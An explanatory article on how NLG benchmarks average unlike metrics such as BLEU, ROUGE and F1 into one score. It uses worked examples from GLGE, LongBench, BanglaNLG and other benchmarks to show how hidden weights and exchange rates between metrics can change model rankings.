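# Averaging different text-generation metrics into one overall score: what it is good for and what it hides

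## What is being averaged: which tasks, which metrics, which scores?

A benchmark for text generation is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers compare language models. Each task has inputs, such as sentences to translate or news articles to shorten, and a metric, a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. The metric usually differs between tasks. Many benchmarks then combine each model's task scores into one overall score and rank the models by it. The most common method is the macro-average, the mean of the task scores, which gives every task equal weight.

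### The four main tasks

Dialogue, translation, summarisation and question answering dominate research on text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers from four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and these four tasks accounted for 78.1% of them.

A translation should carry over everything in the source text and add nothing. To score one automatically, researchers compare the model's output (the candidate) with a reference text, usually written by a person for the same input. In *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems*, Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra (2020) point out that this is difficult because a sentence may have many correct translations, and a test set usually holds only a few of them.

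Summarisation means condensing a document to its most important content, and here too the reference is one of many acceptable answers. Question answering can mean copying a short answer, such as a date or a name, from a passage, or the rather different task of writing a free-form explanation, for instance of how jellyfish function without brains.

Dialogue is the most open of the four. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) lists one model's replies to "What are you doing?", which range from "I want to talk to you" to "Get out of here". All are possible replies, and they share almost no words. Some dialogue tasks, such as booking a restaurant table, are narrower, and researchers can check whether the system recorded the customer's request correctly.

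### Metrics that count shared text

Most of the older metrics measure how much text the candidate and the reference have in common, often in units of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). Precision is the share of the candidate's units that occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's units that occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. All three range from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply them by 100.

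**BLEU**, which dates from 2002, is the standard metric for translation and rests on precision. For each n from 1 to 4 it uses pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, where a repeated n-gram counts no more often than the reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

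Here c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a model could get perfect precision by producing only two or three words that are likely to be in the reference. BLEU-1 uses p₁ alone, with the same penalty. BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, though most papers report it on a scale of 0 to 100. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a decent sentence with no four-word match scores zero. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) noted in *METEOR* that this can make BLEU meaningless for single sentences. Researchers normally pool the counts over the whole test set and compute BLEU once.

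**ROUGE** is the usual metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 originally measured recall of single words and word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Current software usually reports an F1 version of each, so "ROUGE-2" can refer to recall in one paper and F1 in another. Both range from 0 to 1.

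**METEOR** was Banerjee and Lavie's answer to BLEU. It pairs up the words of the two texts, starting with identical words, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms. Precision and recall over the paired words go into a mean that strongly favours recall:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR then accounts for word order. It groups the paired words into the fewest possible chunks, each an unbroken run in both texts, and computes a penalty of 0.5 × (chunks / paired words)³. The final score is Fmean × (1 − penalty), again between 0 and 1. Banerjee and Lavie give the example of "the president spoke to the audience" scored against the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". All six candidate words are paired, in two chunks, so the penalty is only about 0.02 and the score is 0.85.

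**chrF**, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, counts matching character sequences instead of words, so a word with the wrong ending still gets most of its credit. This matters in heavily inflected languages. The formula is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where P and R are precision and recall averaged over character n-grams of different lengths. *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a documentation page from the translation vendor Language Weaver, gives the standard settings as n-grams of up to six characters and β = 2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision. Scores range from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100.

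**Exact match** and **token F1** come from question answering. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, defines both. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. Token F1 treats the answer and reference as unordered bags of words and computes their F1, taking the best result over the available references. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For example, one mismatch in the data is "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives 0, while token F1 gives 67 because both words of the shorter phrase match and they make up half of the four words left in the longer one once "the" is removed. These differences add up. When *SQuAD* scored people's answers against other people's answers, they got 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1.

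**Distinct-n** needs no reference text. It is the number of different n-grams in a model's outputs divided by the total number of words generated, and it is meant to expose dialogue models that give everyone the same reply. In one of the experiments in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, four stock sentences, including "I don't know", made up 32% of the baseline model's output. Distinct-n lies between 0 and 1, but in practice the values are tiny. On a set of Twitter conversations, the baseline had a Distinct-1 of 0.023 and a Distinct-2 of 0.107, compared with a BLEU of 4.31 on a 100-point scale.

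**Character error rate** is used where spelling matters, as in transcribing speech or converting text between scripts. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the candidate into the reference, divided by the number of characters in the reference. Zero is perfect, and a wrong output that is long enough can score above 1. Because lower is better, the rate has to be reversed before it is averaged with BLEU, for instance by subtracting it from 1.

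### Learned metrics and model judges

Newer metrics use a trained model instead of counting identical strings. *BERTScore* (2019) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent each token (a word or word fragment) in its context. For every token in the candidate, BERTScore finds the reference token with the most similar embedding. Precision is the average of these similarities, recall is calculated the same way starting from the reference, and F1 combines the two. "Favorite" can therefore earn credit when the reference says "most loved". The score also depends on which language model is used, and the paper recommends one model for English and another for other languages, so two BERTScores are comparable only if they come from the same setup.

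COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the source sentence, the candidate translation and the reference translation. The scale of its output depends on the version. According to Yang and colleagues, it has been the second most common automatic metric in translation papers since 2022, behind BLEU.

The other recent addition is the language model as judge. Researchers prompt a model to rate a text on whatever scale the prompt sets. Yang and colleagues found this practice in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025.

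### One sentence, six scores

Even simple counting metrics disagree widely about a single sentence. Sai and colleagues provide a useful test case, translated from French. The reference translation is "The grapefruit is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved." The candidate, which is also a good translation, is "Grapefruit is my favorite fruit, but banana is her most beloved."

With capitals and punctuation removed, the candidate has 11 words and the reference has 14. All of the candidate's words except "favorite" and "beloved" match, which makes nine. Six of its ten pairs of adjacent words match.

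| Metric | Calculation | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 (articles removed) | 2 × 9 / (11 + 12) | 78.3 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 version | 2 × 9 / (11 + 14) | 72.0 |
| BLEU-1 | 9/11 × e^(1 − 14/11) | 62.3 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 version | 2 × 6 / (10 + 13) | 52.2 |
| BLEU, n = 1 to 4 | e^(1 − 14/11) × (9/11 × 6/10 × 3/9 × 1/8)^(1/4) | 28.8 |
| Exact match | not identical | 0 |

Every row scores the same sentence. Token F1 is highest partly because it ignores the two instances of "the" that the candidate lacks. BLEU-1 uses the same nine matches but penalizes the candidate for being three words short. Scores drop quickly for metrics that use longer n-grams, because each substituted word prevents a match for every n-gram that contains it. For a sentence like this one, 60 would be an ordinary BLEU-1 score but an excellent four-gram BLEU score.

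(These are measures of overlap, and overlap can part company with meaning. Sai and colleagues pair this candidate with a worse one that copies the reference except for calling the grapefruit "my most expensive fruit". Its BLEU-1 is 92.9.)

### From outputs to an overall score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmark evaluation as choosing the test items, scoring the model on each, and aggregating the item scores. With several tasks, the arithmetic has three steps once the items are fixed: scoring each item, aggregating the item scores within each task, and aggregating the task scores.

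1. **Item.** Model m produces an output for item i of task t, and the metric gives it a score x(m, t, i). For exact match this is 0 or 1.
2. **Task.** The item scores combine into a task score s(m, t), usually their mean. If the task has several metrics, each gives its own result and s(m, t) is normally the mean of those results.
3. **Benchmark.** The task scores combine into the overall score S(m). For T tasks, the macro-average is

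S(m) = [s(m, 1) + s(m, 2) + … + s(m, T)] / T

A more general version gives each task a weight w(t), with the weights adding up to 1, and defines S(m) as the sum of w(t) × s(m, t) over all tasks. The macro-average is the case where every weight is 1/T.

BLEU and Distinct-n do not quite fit the first step. Researchers compute them from counts pooled over all outputs, so there is a task score but no item scores that average to it. This does not affect the third step, which uses only the value of s(m, t).

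### Where the single average came from

Averaging scores across tasks became common in language understanding, where most tasks have one right answer per item. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. Its website showed the score for each task but ranked systems by the macro-average of those scores. For tasks with two metrics, the task score was the average of the two.

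GLUE already mixed different metrics. Most tasks used accuracy, some added F1, and the grammaticality task used the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on the Matthews correlation, while guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task gets an accuracy of about 50%. Still, all of these metrics checked answers against known labels.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced decaNLP, a benchmark that combined translation and summarisation with eight other tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and turning questions into database queries. It scored translation with BLEU, summarisation with the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and the other tasks with some form of exact match or F1. The overall score, called the decaScore, was the sum of these ten metrics, each from 0 to 100, giving a total between 0 and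 1,000. Because the set of tasks is fixed, the sum ranks models exactly as the mean would.

McCann and colleagues add the metrics up because this "avoids issues that arise from weighing different metrics". But a plain sum still weighs them, since it gives a point of BLEU the same weight as a point of exact match. Their best jointly trained model had a decaScore of 571.7, including 86.4 points from sentiment analysis and 13.7 from translation. The runner-up had a lower total, 562.7, but a higher translation score, 16.1. The two models' training differed only in that the best model was first trained on question answering alone. The sum also gives test sets equal weight regardless of their size. The pronoun task had 100 test items and the database task 15,878, both scored by exact match, so one pronoun question moved the decaScore as much as about 159 database queries.

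*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, describes how GLUE became a marker of progress for the whole field. GLUE's single score made that progress easy to follow. GPT scored 72.8, BERT scored 80.2, and by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. That system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

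Those figures come from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a harder, eight-task successor to GLUE that kept the same scoring. It weighted the tasks equally, "lacking a fair criterion" for doing anything else. It also required every task to have an automatic metric that corresponds well to human judgement, and reported that some text-generation tasks failed this test because of problems with ROUGE and BLEU.

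*GLGE* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of eight text-generation tasks scored with ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, F1 and Distinct-n. It follows GLUE in giving each task the same weight.

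## How do benchmarks turn many metrics into one number?

When a benchmark gives every task the same weight, as GLUE and GLGE do, its designers still have to pick a metric for each task, put the metrics on a similar scale, make sure that higher is better on all of them, and decide what to average first. Papers usually cover these choices in a paragraph, but any of them can change which model ranks first.

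### GLGE: average within tasks, then across tasks

All eight GLGE tasks are in English. Four are summarisation tasks. In CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the model writes short summaries of news articles, and in Gigaword and MSNews it writes headlines for them. In SQuAD 1.1 and MSQG, the model writes a question that fits a given passage and answer. In CoQA, it answers questions in a conversation about a passage, and in PersonaChat it plays a described character in a dialogue.

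As in GLUE, Liu and colleagues first average the metrics within each task, then average the eight task scores. They use ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for summarisation, and ROUGE-L, four-gram BLEU and METEOR for question writing. For PersonaChat they use BLEU-1, BLEU-2, Distinct-1 and Distinct-2, and for CoQA only F1.

Raw Distinct values were usually below 0.01, while the other metrics were on a scale of 0 to 100, so Liu and colleagues multiplied Distinct by 100 to bring it to the same order of magnitude. This is sensible for a ratio, but the choice of factor can change how models rank. On Microsoft's GLGE leaderboard, CTRLgen is first with 37.6 and P3LM is second with 37.4. P3LM's dialogue is much more varied, with a Distinct-2 of 13.7 (after the multiplication) against 6.8 for CTRLgen. If Distinct were left unscaled, CTRLgen's lead would be about 0.4 instead of 0.2, and if the factor were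 200, P3LM would be first.

The leaderboard also lists two of the baselines that Liu and colleagues trained, ProphetNet-large with 36.5 and BART-large with 35.8. Readers can recompute both models' task scores from the published metrics. For example, ProphetNet-large's PersonaChat score is (46.7 + 39.0 + 1.3 + 7.5) / 4 = 23.6.

| Task | ProphetNet-large | BART-large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
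| CNN/DailyMail | 35.5 | 35.4 | +0.1 |
| Gigaword | 32.2 | 30.5 | +1.7 |
| XSum | 34.0 | 34.8 | −0.8 |
| MSNews | 36.2 | 35.7 | +0.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | +0.4 |
| MSQG | 23.7 | 24.1 | −0.4 |
| CoQA | 73.0 | 68.6 | +4.4 |
| PersonaChat | 23.6 | 24.8 | −1.2 |
| Sum | 291.7 | 286.8 | +4.9 |
| Overall score (sum / 8) | 36.46 | 35.85 | +0.61 |

CoQA accounts for 4.4 of the 4.9 points, or about 90% of ProphetNet-large's lead. On the other seven tasks the two models are practically tied, with means of 31.24 and 31.17, and BART-large is ahead on three of them. ProphetNet-large is clearly better at answering questions in conversation, but the result doesn't justify calling it the better text generator in general.

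GLGE has two harder versions with the same test sets and less training data. GLGE-Medium keeps a random half of the training examples. GLGE-Hard keeps the quarter whose outputs contain the fewest of the test set's common words. On GLGE-Medium, ProphetNet-large still leads BART-large by 35.5 to 35.3, but its 2.9-point lead on CoQA is larger than its total lead summed across tasks (about 2.1 points), so BART-large would be ahead without CoQA. On GLGE-Hard, the CoQA gap shrinks to 0.6 points and BART-large comes first, by 31.0 to 30.5.

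### Hidden weights

CoQA has such a strong effect partly because it has only one metric. In an average of averages, a metric's weight is its task's weight divided by the number of metrics for that task. F1 on CoQA therefore has a weight of 1/8 in the GLGE score, while each ROUGE variant on XSum has 1/24 and each of the four PersonaChat metrics has 1/32. One point of F1 on CoQA counts for as much as three points of ROUGE-1 on XSum or four points of BLEU-1 on PersonaChat. These ratios come from how many metrics researchers happen to report for each kind of task, not from any view about which task matters more.

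The choice of tasks also weights the score. Half of GLGE's tasks are summarisation, so summarisation makes up half of the score, while question answering and dialogue make up an eighth each. Across all tasks, the three versions of ROUGE account for 58% of the score and METEOR for 8%.

Equal weighting is therefore not a single rule, because it depends on what the equal units are. The same published figures for ProphetNet-large and BART-large give three different leads:

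| What counts equally | Weight of CoQA | ProphetNet-large | BART-large | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 23 metric results | 4.3% | 32.7 | 32.5 | 0.2 |
| Each of the 8 tasks (GLGE's rule) | 12.5% | 36.5 | 35.8 | 0.6 |
| Each of the 4 types of task | 25% | 39.9 | 39.0 | 0.9 |

All three are defensible. The last would probably appeal most to someone who sees GLGE as a test of summarisation, question writing, question answering and dialogue. It also makes the result depend even more on CoQA.

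### How a task gets its metric

Benchmarks often follow convention. *BanglaNLG and BanglaT5* (Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues, 2022) presents a six-task benchmark for Bangla, a language with over 230 million native speakers but few resources for text generation. It scores translation between Bangla and English with SacreBLEU, a standardised implementation of BLEU, "following standard practice". It scores question answering with exact match and F1 because SQuAD 2.0 did. It uses ROUGE-2 for summarisation, headline writing and cross-lingual summarisation, where the article and summary are in different languages.

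Using each task's customary metric keeps new results comparable with old ones. But each metric became standard within its own task, for reasons unrelated to averaging it with the others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used BLEU-1 for dialogue instead of the usual four-gram BLEU, which tends to be so low in dialogue that it doesn't separate models properly. This makes sense for comparing models on dialogue. In an average, however, metrics on which models are further apart have more influence on the ranking. Switching to BLEU-1 therefore gives dialogue more influence in any overall score, although nobody decided that it should matter more.

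(The results table for BanglaNLG has nine figures per model, since translation and cross-lingual summarisation each have two directions and question answering has two metrics. It has no column for an overall score. The average appears in the text instead, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that their own model, BanglaT5, beat the second-best model, mT5, by 4% on average.)

A leaderboard also needs metrics that run automatically, and some tasks don't have a good one. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) chose automatic metrics such as ROUGE-L and F1 for *LongBench*, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs, to avoid the cost of human annotation and of calls to commercial models. Liu and colleagues went further and chose GLGE's tasks to suit the metrics, leaving out casual chat and story generation on the grounds that good outputs vary too much for a few reference texts to cover. This probably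 makes GLGE's scores more trustworthy, but it also makes a high score for "general language generation" weak evidence of skill at the kinds of writing that are hardest to score.

### When lower is better

Nagoudi, El-Shangiti and colleagues (2023) faced a different problem with Dolphin, an Arabic benchmark of 50 test sets in 13 task clusters, because a higher score is not always better. Most clusters use metrics where higher is better, such as BLEU, ROUGE and F1. But the cluster for diacritization, which means restoring the vowel marks that Arabic writers usually leave out, uses character error rate, where lower is better.

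Nagoudi and colleagues published two scores instead of one. Dolphin-H averages the tasks where higher is better, and Dolphin-L averages those where lower is better. AraT5v2 did best on both, with 27.82 on Dolphin-H and 11.67 on Dolphin-L. The rankings below first place can differ. AraBART was second on Dolphin-H with 26.44, while Nagoudi and colleagues single out mT5 on Dolphin-L, with 12.42.

Dolphin could have subtracted the error rate from 100 and kept one score. A Dolphin-L of 11.67 would then become 88.33, about three times AraT5v2's average on the other tasks. The high value is harmless in itself, since subtracting every model's error rate from 100 leaves the differences between models the same size. It is harder to decide whether a one-point rise in error rate should cancel out a one-point gain in BLEU, and splitting the score avoids that decision.

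Dolphin's definition of its overall score also leaves the level of averaging unclear. Nagoudi and colleagues define the score as the macro-average "across task clusters, where each task is weighted equally", which could mean that either clusters or individual test sets count equally. The cluster for translating text that switches between Arabic and another language has six test sets, while the cluster for turning tables into text has one. A point on the table-to-text set therefore counts as much as six points on one of those translation sets if clusters are weighted equally, but only as much as one point if test sets are.

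### Long documents: SCROLLS and LongBench

Several generations of benchmarks for long inputs have mixed summarisation with question answering, which makes them useful for following this practice over time. *SCROLLS* (2022) combined seven English datasets with inputs such as government reports, television scripts and whole novels. Three are summarisation datasets scored with ROUGE, two are question-answering datasets scored with F1, and the other two, a set of multiple-choice questions and a task on legal contracts, are scored with exact match. The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores.

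For summarisation, *SCROLLS* combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), while GLGE uses the ordinary mean. ProphetNet-large, for example, scored 44.2, 21.1 and 41.3 on CNN/DailyMail, which gives an ordinary mean of 35.5 and a geometric mean of 33.8. An extra point on any of the three metrics raises the ordinary mean by 0.33. The geometric mean depends on proportional improvement, so it rises by 0.53 for an extra point of ROUGE-2, which starts lower, and by only 0.25 for an extra point of ROUGE-1. The choice of mean therefore also sets the metrics' weights, and here the geometric mean makes a point of ROUGE-2 count about twice as much as a point of ROUGE-1.

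*ZeroSCROLLS* (2023), a version for models that get no training on the tasks, kept the geometric mean but applied it to each summary separately. A summary that shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference therefore scores zero, even if many single words match. *ZeroSCROLLS* also added new kinds of metric. One halves the score for every ten points by which a numerical answer is off. Another measures how well a model puts items in order, and a random order gets 50% on average. The overall score is still the mean over tasks, even though a random order scores higher on this metric than many good summaries do in ROUGE.

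LongBench is larger, with 21 datasets in English, Chinese and programming languages. Bai and colleagues sort them into six categories and use four kinds of metric: F1 for most question answering, ROUGE-L for summaries, accuracy for classification and retrieval, and edit similarity (how close the output is to the correct line, character by character) for code completion. The overall score is the mean of the six category averages. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the best model they tested, that is

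(45.1 + 36.2 + 23.9 + 57.6 + 51.0 + 54.1) / 6 = 44.7

The categories contain different numbers of datasets, which again gives the datasets hidden weights. Each of the two code completion datasets makes up 1/12 of the overall score, while each of the four summarisation datasets makes up 1/24.

Bai and colleagues also report separate English and Chinese scores, which show the effect of the weighting. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scores 44.0 in English, 44.5 in Chinese, and 44.7 overall, though an ordinary average of the two language scores would fall between them. The category of artificial tests has three datasets, while most of the other categories have four. Chinese supplies one dataset in each category, so it has a weight of a third in the artificial tests and a quarter in those with four. The model did very well on the Chinese artificial test, a retrieval task where it scored 77.5, and the extra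 weight raises the overall score above both language scores.

Later papers don't always use LongBench's original formula. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025), which tests its own method on LongBench, defines the final score as the average across all included tasks. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, this would give 43.5 instead of 44.7. Both numbers would be called a "LongBench score", although the 1.2-point difference between them is larger than ProphetNet-large's lead in GLGE.

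### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Averaging different metrics is still common in this area. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 test items in English and Chinese, with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. It uses F1, accuracy, a looser form of exact match, and two metrics for ranking and ordering. For summaries, it averages a ROUGE-L score and a semantic similarity score, using the best match among three reference summaries each time. All of these scores range from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the average over all items, multiplied by 100.

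Chen and colleagues planned the number of items so that this method gives each task nearly equal weight. There are 25 subtasks with 60 items each, so every subtask makes up 4% of the score. The subtasks belong to 11 main tasks, of which eight have two subtasks and three have three, so each main task has a weight of 8% or 12%. Summarisation of long documents makes up 8% of this newer score, compared with 43% in *SCROLLS*, where it had three of the seven datasets. Among the metrics, F1 has the most influence because it is used for eight subtasks.

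Other designers have stopped mixing metrics. Chen and colleagues' comparison of long-context benchmarks lists LongBench v2, the 2025 successor to LongBench, as having a single metric. When every task uses the same metric, the units match, but a point may still be harder to gain on one task than on another.

Developers' choice of benchmarks for model announcements has moved in the same direction. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) lists the tests in the papers that introduced four well-known model families. Only the Llama 3 paper includes *ZeroSCROLLS*. Most of the other tests are exams, mathematics problems and programming exercises with answers that a program can check. Sassella and colleagues combined such tests in two ways, by score and by rank.

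### Artificial Analysis and its Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, one of the main composite scores of 2026, does not use BLEU or ROUGE, but it still has the problem of unlike units. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, with 25% for each category.

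| Category | Evaluation | Weight | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rating from comparisons with other models |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives completed, or zero for a task with a rule violation |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of answers that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Software tests and a model judge |
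| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of tasks passed |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of tasks passed |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Share of problems solved |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 10% and 5% | Accuracy, and 1 minus the hallucination rate |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |

The weights are stated explicitly, which is better than letting the number of metrics determine them. The hallucination rate is subtracted from 1 because lower is better, a conversion that Nagoudi and colleagues chose not to apply to character error rate.

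AA-Briefcase needs more work. Its result is an Elo rating, the kind of number used to rank chess players, which in this case combines head-to-head comparisons of the models' work with a pass rate on fixed criteria. An Elo rating has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to the score, which after the 15% weight is worth 0.75 points on an index that runs to 100. To gain as much from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model would have to solve about five more of its 66 tasks. That exchange rate depends on the constant 2,000. With a range of 1,000, the same Elo gain would be worth about ten tasks. Artificial Analysis keeps the right to change the constants as models improve, so that the scores stay spread out.

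As in decaNLP, individual questions have very different weights. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the CritPt subset has 40, but each makes up 10% of the index, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

An overall score hides more when a model's category scores vary widely. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Its overall score is 26.0, more than five points from every category score.

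The contents of the index also change often. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. A test no longer helps to rank the leading models when they all do well on it. Changing the tests also puts totals from different versions on different scales. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51, but that score can't be compared with a version 5 result to measure progress.

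Artificial Analysis calls the index a more useful synthesis for comparing language models than any other existing metric, but grants that it may not apply to every use. The company appears to take this limitation seriously. When it announced version 4.1 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the average cost, time and output length per task alongside the total. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* also describes indexes for single professions, such as law or finance, each with its own weights.

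### GEM: no overall score

Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021), in *The GEM Benchmark*, decided against an overall score. GEM covers summarisation, dialogue, text simplification and the description of structured data, with eleven datasets in 18 languages. Its designers worried that a leaderboard reduces progress to one number, which researchers then optimise without regard to things like model size or fairness. They thought the danger was greater in text generation than elsewhere, because no single metric describes performance and it is often unclear which metric to optimise.

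They say that decaNLP and GLGE "focus only on a single metric" and may therefore mischaracterise a system. Taken literally, this is unfair to GLGE, which reports up to four metrics for a task and shows them all on its leaderboard. But the CoQA calculation above supports it as a criticism of ranking systems by the total.

Gehrmann and colleagues also argue that the goals of text generation can conflict, and they want the trade-offs to stay visible. A model can produce more varied text by choosing its words more randomly, but the quality suffers. ROUGE tends to favour longer summaries, which not every reader wants. GLGE's PersonaChat score averages two measures of overlap and two of variety, so a gain on one kind can offset a loss on the other and leave the total unchanged.

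In one example from their first results, four models described restaurants from a list of facts and were scored on seven metrics. A fairly simple model, an LSTM, came first on METEOR, BLEU, all three versions of ROUGE and BERTScore, but third on BLEURT, a learned metric trained on human ratings. An average would hardly reflect this disagreement, because the BLEURT scores for this task run from 0.19 to 0.41 while ROUGE-1 is above 70. A majority vote would pick the LSTM, but that isn't obviously right either, because five of the six metrics that rank it first count matching words or phrases, and only BERTScore and BLEURT are designed to compare meaning.

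GEM has an interactive chart instead of a ranking. Each metric is a vertical axis, each result is a line across the axes, and users can filter by task, model or range of scores. Gehrmann and colleagues hope that people will say which kinds of metric and which difficulties a system improves on, rather than conclude that it "performs the best". They also planned to score submissions with some unannounced metrics, to make it harder to tune a model to the test. They let researchers submit results for only some of the tasks, which a benchmark with a single average can't easily allow.

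GEM leaves readers who have to choose one model to weigh the results themselves. This is not hard with only a few metrics. *LC-Eval* (2025), another benchmark for long inputs in two languages, reports three question-answering metrics on separate rows and averages each one only across input lengths. In English, Qwen 2.5-14B scores 44.2 on ROUGE-L, 100.0 on language accuracy and 64.4 on recall of entities and their relations. GPT-4o scores 43.3, 97.6 and 78.8. Averaging the three rows would put GPT-4o ahead by 73.2 to 69.5. The separate rows show that Qwen is slightly better on two metrics and that GPT-4o's advantage is entirely in recall.

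## What does the average assume about a point on each metric?

Averaging the three LC-Eval rows puts GPT-4o ahead because its 14.4-point lead in recall outweighs Qwen's leads of 0.9 points on ROUGE-L and 2.4 on language accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer GPT-4o only if a point of recall is worth roughly as much as a point on the other two metrics. Taking a plain mean of different metrics always involves an assumption of this kind. Metrics are commensurable if a point on one is worth a known amount on another. The exchange rate between two metrics is how many points on one make up for a point on the other in the overall score. In a plain mean of task scores with one metric each, this rate is always one to one.

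### The argument against adding unlike points

The case against such averages runs as follows.

1. One more point of BLEU, ROUGE-2 or F1 on a task raises a plain mean by the same amount.
2. This is correct only if the three points are worth the same, in terms of whatever the overall score is supposed to measure.
3. The definitions of the metrics give no reason to think so, since each counts a different kind of overlap with the reference text.
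4. When each of two models is better on some of the tasks, the exchange rate can determine which has the higher mean.
5. In those cases, the ranking is partly a product of the units.

*skLEP* (2025), a benchmark for understanding Slovak, calls the equal weighting of score differences across tasks "a strong assumption". The assumption is easy to miss because scores that all run from 0 to 100 seem to share a unit.

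Someone defending a plain average can argue that a point is worth about the same on each metric, or that models' results agree so well across tasks that any difference in a point's worth rarely matters.

### Second place in BanglaNLG

The results Bhattacharjee and colleagues published for six models show how much can depend on the exchange rate. In this table, if a task has two published figures, its score is their average. The means are calculated from the published results.

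| Model | Translation | Summaries | Question answering | Dialogue | Headlines | Cross-lingual summaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaT5 | 24.35 | 13.70 | 71.65 | 19.00 | 13.80 | 5.20 | 24.6 |
| mT5 | 23.65 | 10.30 | 62.15 | 17.50 | 9.60 | 1.70 | 20.8 |
| mBART-50 | 22.60 | 10.40 | 56.15 | 18.50 | 11.20 | 4.55 | 20.6 |
| IndicBART (unified) | 22.35 | 8.90 | 62.60 | 14.80 | 7.90 | 4.40 | 20.2 |
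| XLM-ProphetNet | 21.45 | 7.80 | 55.15 | 20.00 | 9.50 | 4.45 | 19.7 |
| IndicBART (separate) | 21.60 | 9.20 | 58.25 | 14.10 | 9.10 | 3.85 | 19.4 |
| Gap between best and worst | 2.90 | 5.90 | 16.50 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 3.50 | |

mT5 comes second, as it does in the paper's text, but it leads mBART-50 by only 0.25 points and is behind on four of the six tasks. It is 6 points ahead on question answering and 1.05 ahead on translation, and it loses 5.55 points in total on the other four. If k is a factor that multiplies everyone's question-answering score, mT5's lead summed over the tasks is

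6k + 1.05 − 5.55 = 6k − 4.5

This is positive only if k is above 0.75. Multiply the question-answering scores by anything less and mBART-50 is second.

A factor of 0.75 is plausible. The question-answering test has 2,504 items. If its designers had added 835 questions that all six models got wrong, every score on the task would have fallen by a quarter. The models would have kept the same order on question answering, but mT5 and mBART-50 would have swapped places overall.

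### Equal weights, unequal influence

Question answering affects the ranking this much because the models' scores on it are so far apart. The gap between the best and worst model is 16.5 points in question answering but only 2.9 in translation. How high the scores are on a metric doesn't matter, so adding 30 points to every model's translation score would leave the order of the means unchanged.

One way to measure a task's influence is its share of the variance in the overall scores (its covariance with the total, divided by the variance of the total). All six tasks have a weight of 17%, but question answering accounts for 47% of the variance, summaries and headlines for about 16% each, translation and dialogue for 9% each, and cross-lingual summaries for 4%.

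Dropping one task at a time gives a similar result. Without question answering, three of the 15 pairs of models change order. Without dialogue, two do, and without headlines, one does. Dropping any of the other three tasks doesn't change the order. Question answering is therefore the most influential task, but it doesn't determine the order alone. IndicBART (unified) beats mT5 on question answering but comes fourth overall.

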